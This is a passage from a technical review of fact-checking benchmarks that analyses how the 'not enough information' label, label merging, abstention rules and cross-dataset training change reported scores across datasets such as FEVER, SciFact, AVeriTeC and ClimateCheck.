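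Atanasova and colleagues then added shortened evidence to the training data, labelled NEI, whenever the two other models agreed that it had become insufficient. This avoided paying people to label it. They also added a distracting sentence, once on its own, labelled NEI, and once attached to the full evidence, with the original label. On the shortened examples, BERT's macro-F1 rose from 58 to 75 for HoVer and from 60 to 67 for FEVER. No model gained more than 2.6 points on the ordinary tests, so those tests do little to measure whether a model can recognise insufficient evidence.

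After the extra training, BERT no longer classified "The album was originally released on 2 April 1990" as support for the claim that Atlantic Records released a Celine Dion album. Some errors remained, such as RoBERTa still labelling "The Times is a website" refuted with no evidence, perhaps because of something it learned in earlier training.

### Changing the text at test time

The text paired with an NEI claim can also change a model's score without any retraining. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched their small open model from a small evidence collection to all of Wikipedia, the drop in its score came from the 65 NEI claims, which were taken from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0. In the small collection, 39 of these claims had no passages on their subject, and the model got 38 of them right. The other 26 had passages that annotators had marked for a related claim, and the model got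 only 11 right.

When the model could search all of Wikipedia, its accuracy on the same NEI claims fell from 75% to 22%. The number of correct answers fell from 24 to 6 out of 34 on FEVER, and from 25 to 8 out of 31 on FEVER 2.0. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of supported or refuted, and three were technical failures. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check how many of those 48 verdicts had good evidence behind them.

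### What a dataset should report

Qiu and colleagues end with a checklist for any benchmark or system with an NEI label. It asks for:

1. the family that produced each NEI example;
2. a check of surface features such as length and shared words, for each label and family;
3. which hard examples people have checked, with a margin of error if there are few;
4. NEI scores for each family and for the worst one, beside any overall score;
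5. how often the system wrongly answers supported, and how often refuted, on NEI claims;
6. the model and how it was trained.

They also advise builders to choose families that resemble what their search step will return, and to include at least one easy family as a control and one related family that people have checked. The checking takes the most work, as they found when only 54 of their 250 candidates were usable. Recording each example's family takes almost no effort while the examples are being made, but the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

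The fifth item matters most to users, because they may act on an unproven claim labeled "supported", while a wrong "refuted" at least prompts doubt. The second item would have exposed the flaw in Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' benchmark, which took its refuted and NEI claims from different datasets.

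## How the choice of labels changes a score

A program's score depends on its answers, how many labels the test uses and which claims the test leaves out. For example, two programs, A and B, might check the same 300 claims, of which annotators have labelled 100 supported, 100 refuted and 100 NEI (not enough information).

| Gold label | A answers supported / refuted / NEI | B answers supported / refuted / NEI |
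|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80 / 5 / 15 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Refuted | 10 / 55 / 35 | 15 / 75 / 10 |
| NEI | 15 / 25 / 60 | 20 / 10 / 70 |

A labels most of the supported claims correctly but often confuses refuted with NEI. B seldom confuses those two labels, but it misses more than a third of the supported claims. The next table shows five ways of scoring these answers, each beside the best score a program could get by giving one answer every time.

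| Scoring | A | B | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 65.0% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| Refuted and NEI merged | 85.0% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Supported and NEI merged | 75.0% | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| NEI claims dropped | 67.5% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| NEI claims dropped, NEI answers skipped | 90.0% | 84.8% | 50.0% |

B wins with three labels. If the test merges refuted and NEI, as HoVer did because its annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart, A wins by more than eight points. The reason is simple arithmetic:

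$$\text{merged accuracy} = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\text{mix-ups between the merged labels}}{\text{all claims}}$$

A confuses refuted and NEI 60 times and B only 20 times, so merging the two labels raises A's accuracy by 20 points and B's by less than 7. Merging labels never lowers accuracy, and it raises accuracy most for the program that confused the merged labels most often.

Merging refuted and NEI also reverses the ranking of A and B by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A's kappa rises from 0.475 to 0.667, while B's falls from 0.55 to 0.475. The correction accounts for two labels being easier to guess than three, but it doesn't restore the mistakes that the merged test no longer counts.

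Dropping the NEI claims, as some users of SciFact did, halves B's lead. On the remaining 200 claims, A still answers NEI 50 times and B 35 times. If the scorer skips those answers instead of counting them as errors, A is ahead again.

Which program is better depends on what it is used for. A is better for someone who wants to keep only the supported sentences of a summary, because 76% of the claims it labels supported are supported, compared with 65% for B. B is better for a journalist looking for false claims, since it finds 75 of the 100 refuted claims and A finds 55. The comparison also depends on the mix of claims. If half the claims were supported and a quarter had each of the other labels, which is close to FEVER's mix, the two programs would tie at 68.75% on three labels.

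### Published results that change in the same way

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a program checks claims by writing queries to a database, typically one with about 11 tables and 4.5 million rows. It reports the precision and recall of 30 language models for each label, on about 1,000 claims split evenly between the three labels. These figures are enough to work out what each model would have scored with refuted and NEI merged.

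Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.1% with three labels, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 74.0%. If refuted and NEI were merged into one label, they would have scored about 84.6% and 85.1%. Gemini's six-point lead disappears, and gpt-oss-20b's half-point lead is about five claims, too few to say which model is better. Much of Gemini's lead came from separating refuted from NEI, and gpt-oss-20b was more often right when it answered supported.

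The smallest model in the test, Qwen3 1.7B, is an extreme case because it answered NEI to almost everything. It correctly labelled 98% of the NEI claims, 6% of the supported ones and 5% of the refuted ones, and scored 36.6%. Merging the refuted and NEI labels would raise this score to about 68%, and dropping the NEI claims would lower it to about 5%.

Theologitis and colleagues attribute most of the gap between commercial and open models to the NEI label. When the database settled a claim, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never answered NEI, whereas a Qwen3 model did so about half the time. But the commercial models often gave a definite verdict on claims that the database could not settle.

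Adding labels can lower scores just as sharply. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when choosing between true and false. Choosing among all six ratings, it was right on 10% of the claims rated True and 47% of those rated Mostly True. Part of the drop is due to chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two labels and one time in six with six.

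### CAAFC and the claims that became false

In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) present a fact-checking program that splits a claim into parts and labels each part true, false or unverifiable. The whole claim is false if any part is false, and otherwise unverifiable if any part is unverifiable. They tested the program on datasets with other labels by mapping those labels to its three.

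CAAFC merges NEI with conflicting evidence/cherry-picking and scores 78.0% on 500 AVeriTeC claims. Two earlier systems, which had to choose among all four labels, scored 75.2% and 72.0%. CAAFC's lead over the better one is 14 claims. The merged label covers 73 claims, and CAAFC can't lose points for confusing the two original labels. Because it outputs only three labels, it has no four-label score to show how much of its lead comes from the merging.

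Their mapping of FACTors, a collection of fact-checked claims, had a larger effect. The test set has 5,000 claims, of which fact-checkers rated 3,735 false, 632 misleading, 264 partially true, 221 true and 148 unverifiable. Eldifrawi and colleagues moved the misleading and partially true claims into false, which raised the share of false claims from 74.7% to 92.6%. The paper reports a score of 87.0% for CAAFC and 84.9% for an earlier model, but a program that called every claim false would have scored 92.6%.

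Counting partially true claims as false makes sense here because the program rejects any claim with a false part. This reason doesn't extend to misleading claims, since every part of a misleading claim may be true, as with Alice's unbeaten election record.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also report scores after "cleaning" the data by removing claims on which three language models, reading evidence from a Google search, all disagreed with the dataset's label. CAAFC's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88% on AVeriTeC and from 87.0% to 91.4% on FACTors. Removing only claims that CAAFC had got wrong would produce both gains. On AVeriTeC, for example, removing 57 errors would turn 390 correct answers out of 500 into 390 out of 443.

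Some of the deleted labels may have been wrong, and three human readers who compared the two sets of evidence for 100 such claims mostly preferred Google's. But newer evidence can overturn a label that was right at the time. One deleted claim, from October 2020, was that ivermectin is a treatment for coronavirus. AVeriTeC's evidence was that nobody yet knew enough, while Google's included trials from 2021 and 2022 that found no meaningful benefit.

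On the cleaned FACTors data, always answering false would give 93.3% accuracy. The best of the three versions of CAAFC, which also used Google's evidence, reached 93.1%. Its macro-F1 was 0.71, compared with about 0.32 for always answering false. It therefore recognises many of the true and unverifiable claims, which isn't visible from its accuracy.

The mismatch lowers CAAFC's score on datasets with two labels. CoverBench has 733 claims labelled true or false, so the scorer counts every "unverifiable" as an error. One claim is that net interest expense changed by 1.0% between 2017 and 2018. The dataset's evidence, a page from a cruise company's accounts, confirms the figure. A program that has only the claim and a web search can't know which company is meant, so "unverifiable" is the right answer.

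Eldifrawi and colleagues use this handicap to argue that merging labels can't explain CAAFC's gains, because CAAFC also beat earlier systems on CoverBench and on DiaHalu, a set of dialogues, where it was at a disadvantage. But CAAFC could have won on CoverBench despite a penalty and still owe its win on AVeriTeC to the merged labels. The DiaHalu result is also weak evidence, since CAAFC was right on 172 of 245 dialogues and GPT-5.2 on 171.

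### When rules turn a verdict into NEI

Programs often answer NEI as a precaution, and these answers are scored the same as judgements that the evidence is insufficient. To find the source of their program's errors, Pavlíček and colleagues examined a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, 66 of which were refuted. The program scored 65%, one point less than if it had always answered refuted.

The program had still learned something. Its balanced accuracy, the average share of each label's claims that it got right, was 57.6%, while always answering refuted would give 25%. It lost most of its points by answering NEI too often. Of the 30 claims it labeled NEI, only six had NEI as their gold label, and 19 were refuted.

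Across the three datasets, 33 supported or refuted claims ended as NEI despite complete evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of them, and automatic rules overruled it on the other 18. These rules exist so that a reader can trace each verdict to a passage. Pavlíček and colleagues counted correct answers before and after applying the rules to measure how many were lost.

| Dataset | Claims | Correct before the rules | Correct after the rules |
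|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 80 | 81 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 69 | 69 |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 71 | 65 |

Most of the AVeriTeC loss came from one rule, which requires proof that a speaker made a statement whenever the claim contains a reporting verb. Across the three datasets, it withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. In one case, the rule was applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. A rule about conflicting passages changed five verdicts that had all been wrong, and three became right.

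Rules like these are easy to fix once noticed. In five of the 18 cases, the model's reasoning and its reading of each passage pointed to the right label and only the final verdict field was wrong, as with the Labor Day claim. A rule that took the label from the model's reading of the passages would have got all five right. End-to-end accuracy showed only that the program abstained too much, so Pavlíček and colleagues recommend reporting the verdict both before and after such rules are applied.

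The model's own 15 NEI answers are harder to classify. For example, it answered NEI to the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, where the evidence described it as science fiction, and to a claim that came from a satirical website. The annotators labeled both claims refuted. NEI would be the correct answer to the film claim under HoVer's strict test for refuted, so some of these answers may be judgments about the evidence that apply a stricter definition of refuted than the dataset's. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted the cases with help from a language model and no independent human check, so the exact division is uncertain.

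### Disagreement and low confidence as NEI

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues designed their method with a cautious rule that answers NEI whenever a language model and the smaller inference model disagree. Across all 2,035 of their scientific claims, all three language models performed worse with the rule.

| Language model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the rule | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
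|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 74.8% | 133 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 75.4% | 145 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 72.2% | 178 | 77 |

Macro-F1 also fell, by 4.0 to 5.4 points. The rule had a reasonable basis, since Qwen3 and the inference model were right 91.2% of the time when they agreed, but they agreed on only 31% of claims. On the rest, Qwen3 alone was right about three-quarters of the time, so the rule replaced a fairly reliable answer with NEI because a much weaker model disagreed.

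Even the reduced scores overstate how well the rule works. The published figures imply that NEI was the correct label for about two-thirds of the claims on which Qwen3 and the inference model disagreed. Half of the claims in the benchmark are NEI, so always answering NEI would give 50.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

Other programs use a confidence threshold for the same purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) changes any verdict to NEI if the model's confidence is below a set level. When that level was raised from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9, one model's accuracy on a subset of FEVER fell from 38% to 34% and then 31%, while its accuracy on Climate-FEVER stayed at 66%.

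The difference comes from the share of NEI claims, which is 30% in the FEVER subset and 65% in the Climate-FEVER data. As the threshold rises, the program answers NEI more often, and its accuracy moves towards the score for always answering NEI. That score is low on FEVER, but on Climate-FEVER it is close to the accuracy the model already had. Rawte and colleagues conclude that the threshold reduces false positives while keeping performance strong, but on Climate-FEVER nearly any rule that produced more NEI answers would have kept accuracy about the same. The problem is partly visible in macro-F1, which fell from 0.37 to 0.35 on Climate-FEVER and from 0.33 to 0.19 on FEVER.

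### Scoring an abstention as an abstention

Evaluating a program that may decline to answer requires two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of claims on which it gives a definite verdict, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those verdicts that are correct. In the invented example, A gives a definite verdict on 190 of the 300 claims and is right on 71% of them, while B gives one on 195 and is right on 72%. Most of B's five-point lead on three labels therefore comes from correctly answering NEI.

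In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several systems the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. In one system, the Tribunal, some models propose findings and another audits them. The Tribunal gives a verdict only if a finding survives the audit, and otherwise it abstains. It never concludes that the evidence is insufficient, but the scorer counts each abstention as "not enough information" (NEI).

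The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims and was right on 153 to 164 of the 300, depending on which models filled the roles. A single model with 9 billion parameters, reading the evidence once, was right on 186. But when the Tribunal gave a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. A newsroom that sends undecided claims to a human checker might therefore prefer the Tribunal, though its staff would have to check nearly half the claims by hand. Abstaining more often doesn't always make the remaining verdicts more accurate. A larger model from the same family as the 9-billion-parameter one abstained far more often than the smaller model, was right on only 156 claims, and was no more accurate on the claims it decided.

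Accuracy on ordinary claims can't show whether a program abstains for the right reason. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore also tested programs after removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. A program that relies on its evidence should abstain on every claim. The single models and the Tribunal still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because a model may remember the answer from its training, but the evidence provided didn't justify them.

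DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 language models PolitiFact's six ratings and added NEI as a way to decline. No PolitiFact claim has NEI as its gold label, so they left it out of the macro-F1 average and analysed its use separately. Abstaining lowers a model's recall on the claim's correct rating, while a wrong guess also lowers its precision on the rating it guessed. Counting NEI as a seventh label would have given it an F1 of zero for every model and lowered a macro-F1 of 0.30 to 0.26 for the same answers.

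## Training on one dataset and testing on another

FEVER has more than a hundred times as many claims as SciFact, because far more people can check a claim about Shakira than one about IL-6 signalling. Researchers would like to train a model on FEVER and use it on scientific papers. Shared label names make this easy to set up, since the model's outputs already match the gold labels. But the topic, claim style, evidence length and number of training examples also differ between the datasets, so a poor result doesn't show that the labels mean different things.

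### One model, eleven datasets

Pan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on each of eleven datasets and tested it on the others. Eight of the datasets have three labels. The collection includes a sentence version and a paragraph version each of FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER. Pan and colleagues made the two Climate-FEVER versions in 2023.

On the three-label datasets, the best model trained on a different dataset scored on average 20.8% lower than a model trained on the target dataset. The gap varied widely. On PUBHEALTH, the best outside model had a macro-F1 of 22.0, against 72.1 for a model trained on PUBHEALTH, but on SciFact's sentence version, the best outside model scored higher than the one trained on that version. For three of the eight test sets, the best outside model had trained on the other version of the same source. Without those pairs, the average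 drop is about 24%.

The next table gives macro-F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the model trained on the sentence version of FEVER. All the test sets use sentences as evidence.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset, three labels | Trained on FEVER, three labels | Trained on FEVER, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 54.27 | 56.15 | 87.37 |
| Climate-FEVER | 62.54 | 48.70 | 80.21 |
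| VitaminC | 86.76 | 62.11 | 79.79 |
| PUBHEALTH | 72.10 | 21.61 | 58.25 |

For the last column, Pan and colleagues removed the NEI claims from both training and testing. The score on SciFact rose by 31 points, which looks like strong evidence that NEI is the label that fails to transfer between datasets.

Part of the rise in macro-F1 occurs because random guessing scores higher with fewer labels. With SciFact's mix of labels, it gives a macro-F1 of about 33 with three labels and 49 with two. The FEVER model covered about 35% of the distance between random guessing and a perfect score with three labels, and about 75% with two. Measured this way, dropping NEI still made a large difference, but a smaller one than in the raw scores.

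The comparison with SciFact's own model is also weak. That model was trained on only 868 claims and had an F1 of 18 on refuted claims, so it was not hard to beat. Pan and colleagues gave no two-label score for a model trained on SciFact, so the 87.37 has no baseline.

The results by label complicate the story further. The "elsewhere" columns average the models trained on other datasets.

| Tested on | Trained elsewhere: supported / refuted / NEI | Trained on the same dataset: supported / refuted / NEI |
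|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 43 / 28 / 44 | 91 / 89 / 87 |
| SciFact | 47 / 22 / 56 | 62 / 18 / 82 |
| Climate-FEVER | 28 / 20 / 64 | 62 / 46 / 79 |
| PUBHEALTH | 21 / 5 / 8 | 91 / 82 / 43 |

Refuted had the lowest score on all eight three-label test sets when the model had trained on a different dataset. Pan and colleagues write that Refuted was also the hardest label for models trained and tested on the same dataset, but their figures show this only for SciFact and Climate-FEVER. On FEVER, VitaminC and PUBHEALTH, those models scored lowest on NEI.

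NEI had the highest score on six of the eight test sets, so it seems to transfer best. But the models' NEI F1 scores of 64 on Climate-FEVER's sentences and 56 on SciFact's are poor evidence that they had learned a meaning of NEI that both datasets share, because a program that always answered NEI would score 78 and 52.

### Was it the amount of training data?

The FEVER model had 145,327 training examples, and the SciFact model had 868. To remove this difference in size, Pan and colleagues trained separate models on 800 examples from each dataset. The FEVER model's score on SciFact fell from 56.15 to 19.64, and they concluded that much of FEVER's success came from the size of its training set.

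That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment can't show much else. The model trained on 800 FEVER examples scored 16.68 on FEVER itself, almost exactly the score for giving every claim the same answer. Several cross-dataset scores also match a constant answer. The VitaminC model's 20.04 on SciFact is the score for always answering "supported", and the Climate-FEVER model's 17.24 is the score for always answering NEI. These models had learned almost nothing about comparing a claim with evidence, so no understanding of the labels could transfer.

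In another experiment, Pan and colleagues trained a program on FEVER to write claims that a given text would support, refute or leave open, then ran it on PUBHEALTH's evidence. A checker trained on these claims scored 69.8 on PUBHEALTH, up from 21.6 and close to the 72.1 of the model trained on PUBHEALTH's own claims. The program had learned the labels only from FEVER, so the gain came from training on PUBHEALTH's kind of text and on a different mix of labels. The same method gave no gain on SciFact, scoring 54.6 against 56.2.

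The claim-writing program also made labeling errors. Two people read 90 of its claims for each of four datasets and found that about 30% did not have the intended label. Most of these errors confused refuted with NEI, which HoVer's annotators also struggled to tell apart.

In the other experiment, the FEVER model was trained further on 150 SciFact examples, 50 for each label. Its macro-F1 on SciFact rose from 56.2 to 76.4, while a model trained on the 150 examples alone scored 33.4. A model that has already learned to compare texts can apparently adapt to a new dataset's conventions from few examples. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning SciFact's use of the labels and how much from learning its biomedical vocabulary, because the 150 examples contain both.

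### Biomedical datasets with different labels

Wadden and colleagues tested transfer among HealthVer, COVID-Fact and SciFact, which cover similar topics. Their program MultiVerS reads a whole abstract and chooses a label. They trained it on each dataset in turn and gave it the relevant abstracts at test time. COVID-Fact has no NEI label, so they removed the NEI items from the other two test sets. The scores are F1 for correctly labelling abstracts as supporting or refuting the claim.

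| Trained on | Tested on HealthVer | Tested on COVID-Fact | Tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 86.2 | 50.2 | 73.3 |
| COVID-Fact | 50.6 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| SciFact | 70.5 | 54.6 | 89.1 |
| All three | 83.0 | 64.3 | 87.8 |

Every model scored 13 to 36 points lower on datasets it wasn't trained on, even when the test excluded the NEI label. A model trained on all three datasets scored lower than each dataset's specialised model, by almost ten points on COVID-Fact.

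COVID-Fact's refuted label may explain some of this. Wadden and colleagues read a sample of the claims that a program had altered to make them false, and judged only about a third to be truly refuted. In one case the program changed "immunity is maintained at 6 months" to "6 weeks". Evidence for six months also supports six weeks, but the dataset labels the altered claim refuted. Removing NEI items therefore doesn't make the remaining labels equivalent across datasets.

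Another MultiVerS test kept the NEI items and shows how far a model can go wrong by abstaining. After training on FEVER alone, the model had an F1 of 1.3 on HealthVer, with 80% precision and 0.7% recall. This means it gave a definite verdict on about five of the 903 claim-abstract pairs and was right on four of them. Training on just 45 HealthVer claims raised the F1 to 53.4.

The FEVER model seems to have required evidence to be far more explicit than HealthVer's annotators did. This could reflect FEVER's cautious annotation rules, but the training method also encouraged NEI answers. Wadden and colleagues paired each training claim with four additional abstracts or pages that contained no evidence, so the model was trained on many more NEI examples than FEVER contains.

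### Turning one label into two

The Fake News Challenge, a competition dataset from 2017, has four labels: agree, disagree, discuss and unrelated. "Discuss" is for text that covers the subject without taking a side, and "unrelated" is for text about something else. The bakery review that never mentions the opening date would probably be "discuss", and an article about whales would be "unrelated". Both would be labeled NEI in FEVER.

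To train on FEVER and test on the Fake News Challenge, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, had to split NEI in two. They used Thorne and colleagues' two ways of finding text for NEI claims, and labelled a pair "discuss" if the sentence came from the nearest Wikipedia page and "unrelated" if it was chosen at random. They made 83% of the NEI claims "unrelated" to match the proportions in the Fake News Challenge. To train on the Fake News Challenge and test on FEVER, they merged "discuss" and "unrelated" into NEI.

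The split is clever, but nobody checked it by reading the pairs. A sentence from the nearest page may have nothing to do with the claim, so the "discuss" label recorded how the researchers found the text rather than what it contained.

The model was right on 83.43% of FEVER's claims and 48.86% of the Fake News Challenge pairs. About 73% of those pairs are "unrelated", so if the test portion has the same mix, always answering "unrelated" would beat the model by more than 20 points.

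Suntwal and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy between datasets to vocabulary, with some evidence. Of 34 statements that contained the phrase "American Author", 31 had the same label, so a model could learn to predict the label from the phrase. They replaced names with tags such as "organization-c1", using the same tag wherever the same name appeared in both claim and evidence. Accuracy on the Fake News Challenge rose to 53.59%. When they trained on the Fake News Challenge and tested on FEVER, more thorough masking raised accuracy from about 41% to 51.77%. The label mapping was the same before and after masking, so vocabulary accounts for at least this much of the loss, though most of the gap remains unexplained.

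### Four benchmarks in 2026

Usmanova and colleagues ran a broader comparison in August 2026, testing complete systems that find evidence and then choose a label. They used AVeriTeC, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck has three labels and 3,199 claims from social media posts about the climate, and systems search 394,269 scientific abstracts for evidence.

The systems included CTU AIC, which won AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, and the runner-up, Sanctuary. Usmanova and colleagues compared them with two sizes of the open language model Llama 3.1 and with several simple programs trained on each dataset. The simple programs took only the claims as input.

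Sanctuary was the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 70.0, but scored 31.5 on ClimateCheck. The published ClimateCheck figures are inconsistent, because Sanctuary's F1 scores for the three labels average about 51, not 31.5. Its score may therefore have fallen by closer to 19 points than 39. Both figures are below the 59.5 scored by a program that only counted the words in the claim, but that program had trained on ClimateCheck's claims and Sanctuary had not.

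The labels can't explain much of this fall, because SciFact and ClimateCheck both use scientific abstracts as evidence and three labels with the same names. The search step is a more likely cause. Sanctuary's first five results contained 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck, where the slang and hashtags in the claims share few words with formal abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues also looked for climate claims within AVeriTeC, to see whether the topic alone made a difference, but found only six.

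To measure how much the search step mattered, they gave the two Llama models the annotators' evidence instead of retrieved text. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. They then repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples. The table shows how many claims it labelled correctly.

| What the model saw | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
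|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 51 | 38 |
| The claim and retrieved passages | 24 | 33 |
| The claim and the annotators' evidence | 55 | 39 |

The model lost 27 correct answers on AVeriTeC when it used the retrieved passages. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which is reasonable, but the meaning of NEI may be part of the problem. A model that answers NEI after reading irrelevant passages has judged those passages correctly, but the scorer counts the answer as an error because the gold label describes other evidence. Without a breakdown by label, there is no way to tell how many of the lost answers were of this kind. Compared with no evidence, the annotators' evidence added only four correct answers on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, so the model could label most of these claims from its training alone.

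### Which errors were really errors?

Usmanova and colleagues found that the distinction between refuted and NEI caused problems on all four datasets. In about 30% of the Climate-FEVER errors they sampled, systems confused NEI with refuted or the reverse. In one example, the claim was that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras, which implies that today's warming is natural. The Wikipedia passage did not address that implication. The gold label was NEI, but the system answered refuted. The guidelines don't specify whether annotators should judge a claim's words or its implication, though PolitiFact's editors would certainly consider the implication.

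They also sampled 40 errors from across the datasets and sorted them into model errors, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. The gold label was wrong or open to dispute in 38% of them, though with only 40 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 53%. The judges were two language models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than people. They agreed on 72% of the cases, a kappa of 0.55.

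The 38% comes only from claims that a system got wrong, so it is not an error rate for the datasets. Seo and colleagues audited items that the models got right as well as ones they got wrong, and found that about 16% of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. Usmanova and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences of less than about five points between systems. That is a sensible rule of thumb, though a sample of 40 can't establish the exact threshold.

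### A fourth label that stays at home

No system in the August study handled conflicting evidence well. F1 for the conflicting-evidence label ranged from 0 to 0.22 on AVeriTeC and Climate-FEVER. Random guessing scored 0.14 on AVeriTeC and 0.13 on Climate-FEVER, and more than half of the systems scored lower than that on each dataset.

A month later, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, showed that a small model can learn the label, at least on one dataset. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and stop when it could give a verdict. They also used the same four labels for six datasets, with "conflicting evidence" replacing the original labels "conflicting", "disputed" and "misleading". They left out SciFact's NEI claims because a web search might settle them.

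| Dataset | Used in training? | F1 on conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates) | yes | 75.9 |
| AVeriTeC | yes | 26.4 |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims from fact-checkers) | no | 29.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | no | 16.2 |

QuanTemp++ supplied most of the model's training examples for this label, but they helped little on Climate-FEVER, where random guessing would score about 14. A claim needs only one supporting and one refuting sentence to get Climate-FEVER's disputed label. OpenFC's instructions are much stricter, requiring credible evidence on both sides and no good way to resolve the conflict.

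OpenFC labeled only 6% of Climate-FEVER's "not enough info" (NEI) claims as NEI, although it was right 83% of the time when it used the label. In Climate-FEVER, NEI means only that five Wikipedia sentences don't settle the claim, so a program that searches the whole web will often find evidence that does, and be marked wrong.

### Separating the labels from everything else

An experiment on label definitions would have to keep the claims and the evidence fixed. Annotators could label the same few thousand pairs twice, first under HoVer's rule that a claim is refuted only if it could not possibly be true, and then under FEVEROUS's rule that it is refuted if it would mislead a reader. Researchers would train one model on each set of labels and test both models on both sets. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of a model trained under definition $i$ and tested under definition $j$, the average cost of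 switching definitions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{11} - s_{21}) + (s_{22} - s_{12})\right]$$

Each bracket compares two models on the same test, so differences in test difficulty cancel out. No published study appears to have done this. Qiu and colleagues kept the claims fixed and changed the text paired with the NEI claims, which tests the effect of how researchers build NEI examples, not how annotators define the label.

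The nearest attempt is *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026), which trained models on 1,008 examples from SciFact or 1,008 from HealthVer and tested them on both. In this set-up, SciFact's NEI examples had no evidence text, while HealthVer's had relevant but inconclusive text. These are the F1 scores for Mistral 7B, the paper's best model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Macro-F1 |
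|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | HealthVer | 71.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| SciFact | HealthVer | 60.1 | 52.9 | 20.1 | 44.4 |
| SciFact | SciFact | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 |
| HealthVer | SciFact | 77.8 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 69.3 |

Measured against a model trained on the target dataset, as in the formula, the loss from transfer is 21 points on HealthVer and 19 on SciFact, an average of 20. Kumar argues that transfer fails in only one direction, because the SciFact model's score fell sharply on HealthVer while the HealthVer model did well on SciFact. But that compares each model with its own score on the dataset it was trained on, and SciFact is the easier test.

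The direction of transfer matters more for individual labels. About two-thirds of the loss on HealthVer came from NEI, which the SciFact model had learned to predict when evidence was absent. On SciFact, NEI accounted for less than half of the loss, and refuted for almost as much. The 20-point loss also reflects the difference between claims taken from search results about COVID-19 and claims that experts rewrote from citations, so the label definitions don't account for all of it.

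An easier version of the experiment could use AmbiFC, which publishes every annotator's vote. Researchers could label a passage refuted if most annotators chose that label, then relabel the same passages so that refuted requires a unanimous vote, and train a model on each set of labels. This would vary how much agreement the label requires, but not the guidelines the annotators followed.

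## Arguments for and against one scheme

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of differing definitions, so anyone who builds a dataset or compares programs has to weigh arguments instead. The main argument for one scheme is that it lets researchers compare a program's results across datasets. A program that scores 70% on one dataset may be good at checking claims, or it may have exploited a quirk of that dataset. Researchers can find out by running it on twenty others, but only if its labels fit all of them. Eldifrawi and colleagues merged the labels of AVeriTeC and FACTors to suit their program's three outputs, and they call such merging "a methodological requirement".

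Scoring a program with three answers against six ratings requires a mapping. Several mappings are usually possible, and the choice can decide which program scores higher, as it did for the invented programs A and B. Readers who see the same label names above two scores will compare the scores whether or not the mappings match.

Shared labels also let researchers pool training data, which is useful when an expert-annotated dataset such as HealthFC has only 750 claims. But pooling can help without shared labels. MultiFC's model was trained on data from 26 fact-checking sites that each used their own ratings, and it did better than separate models for each site. MultiVerS, trained on three biomedical datasets with shared labels, did worse on each than a model trained on that dataset alone.

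A field with little labeled data can also benefit from a larger field's data. Pan and colleagues' model, trained on FEVER and then on only 150 SciFact examples, scored 43 points higher than a model trained on those examples alone. The 150 examples used SciFact's own labels, so the two datasets did not need to share a definition of NEI (not enough information).

Reusable tools are a stronger argument for one scheme. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, tested dozens of datasets for giveaway words. For each dataset, they trained a simple program to predict a claim's label using only which of the 40 most frequent words it contained, and compared the program with random guessing. The test flagged six claim datasets. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all the tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false". One script could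 test every dataset because Thibault and colleagues had first given them all the same labels. But the main test used only true and false claims, so it supports agreeing on those two labels and not necessarily on NEI.

### Seventy-five datasets, four labels

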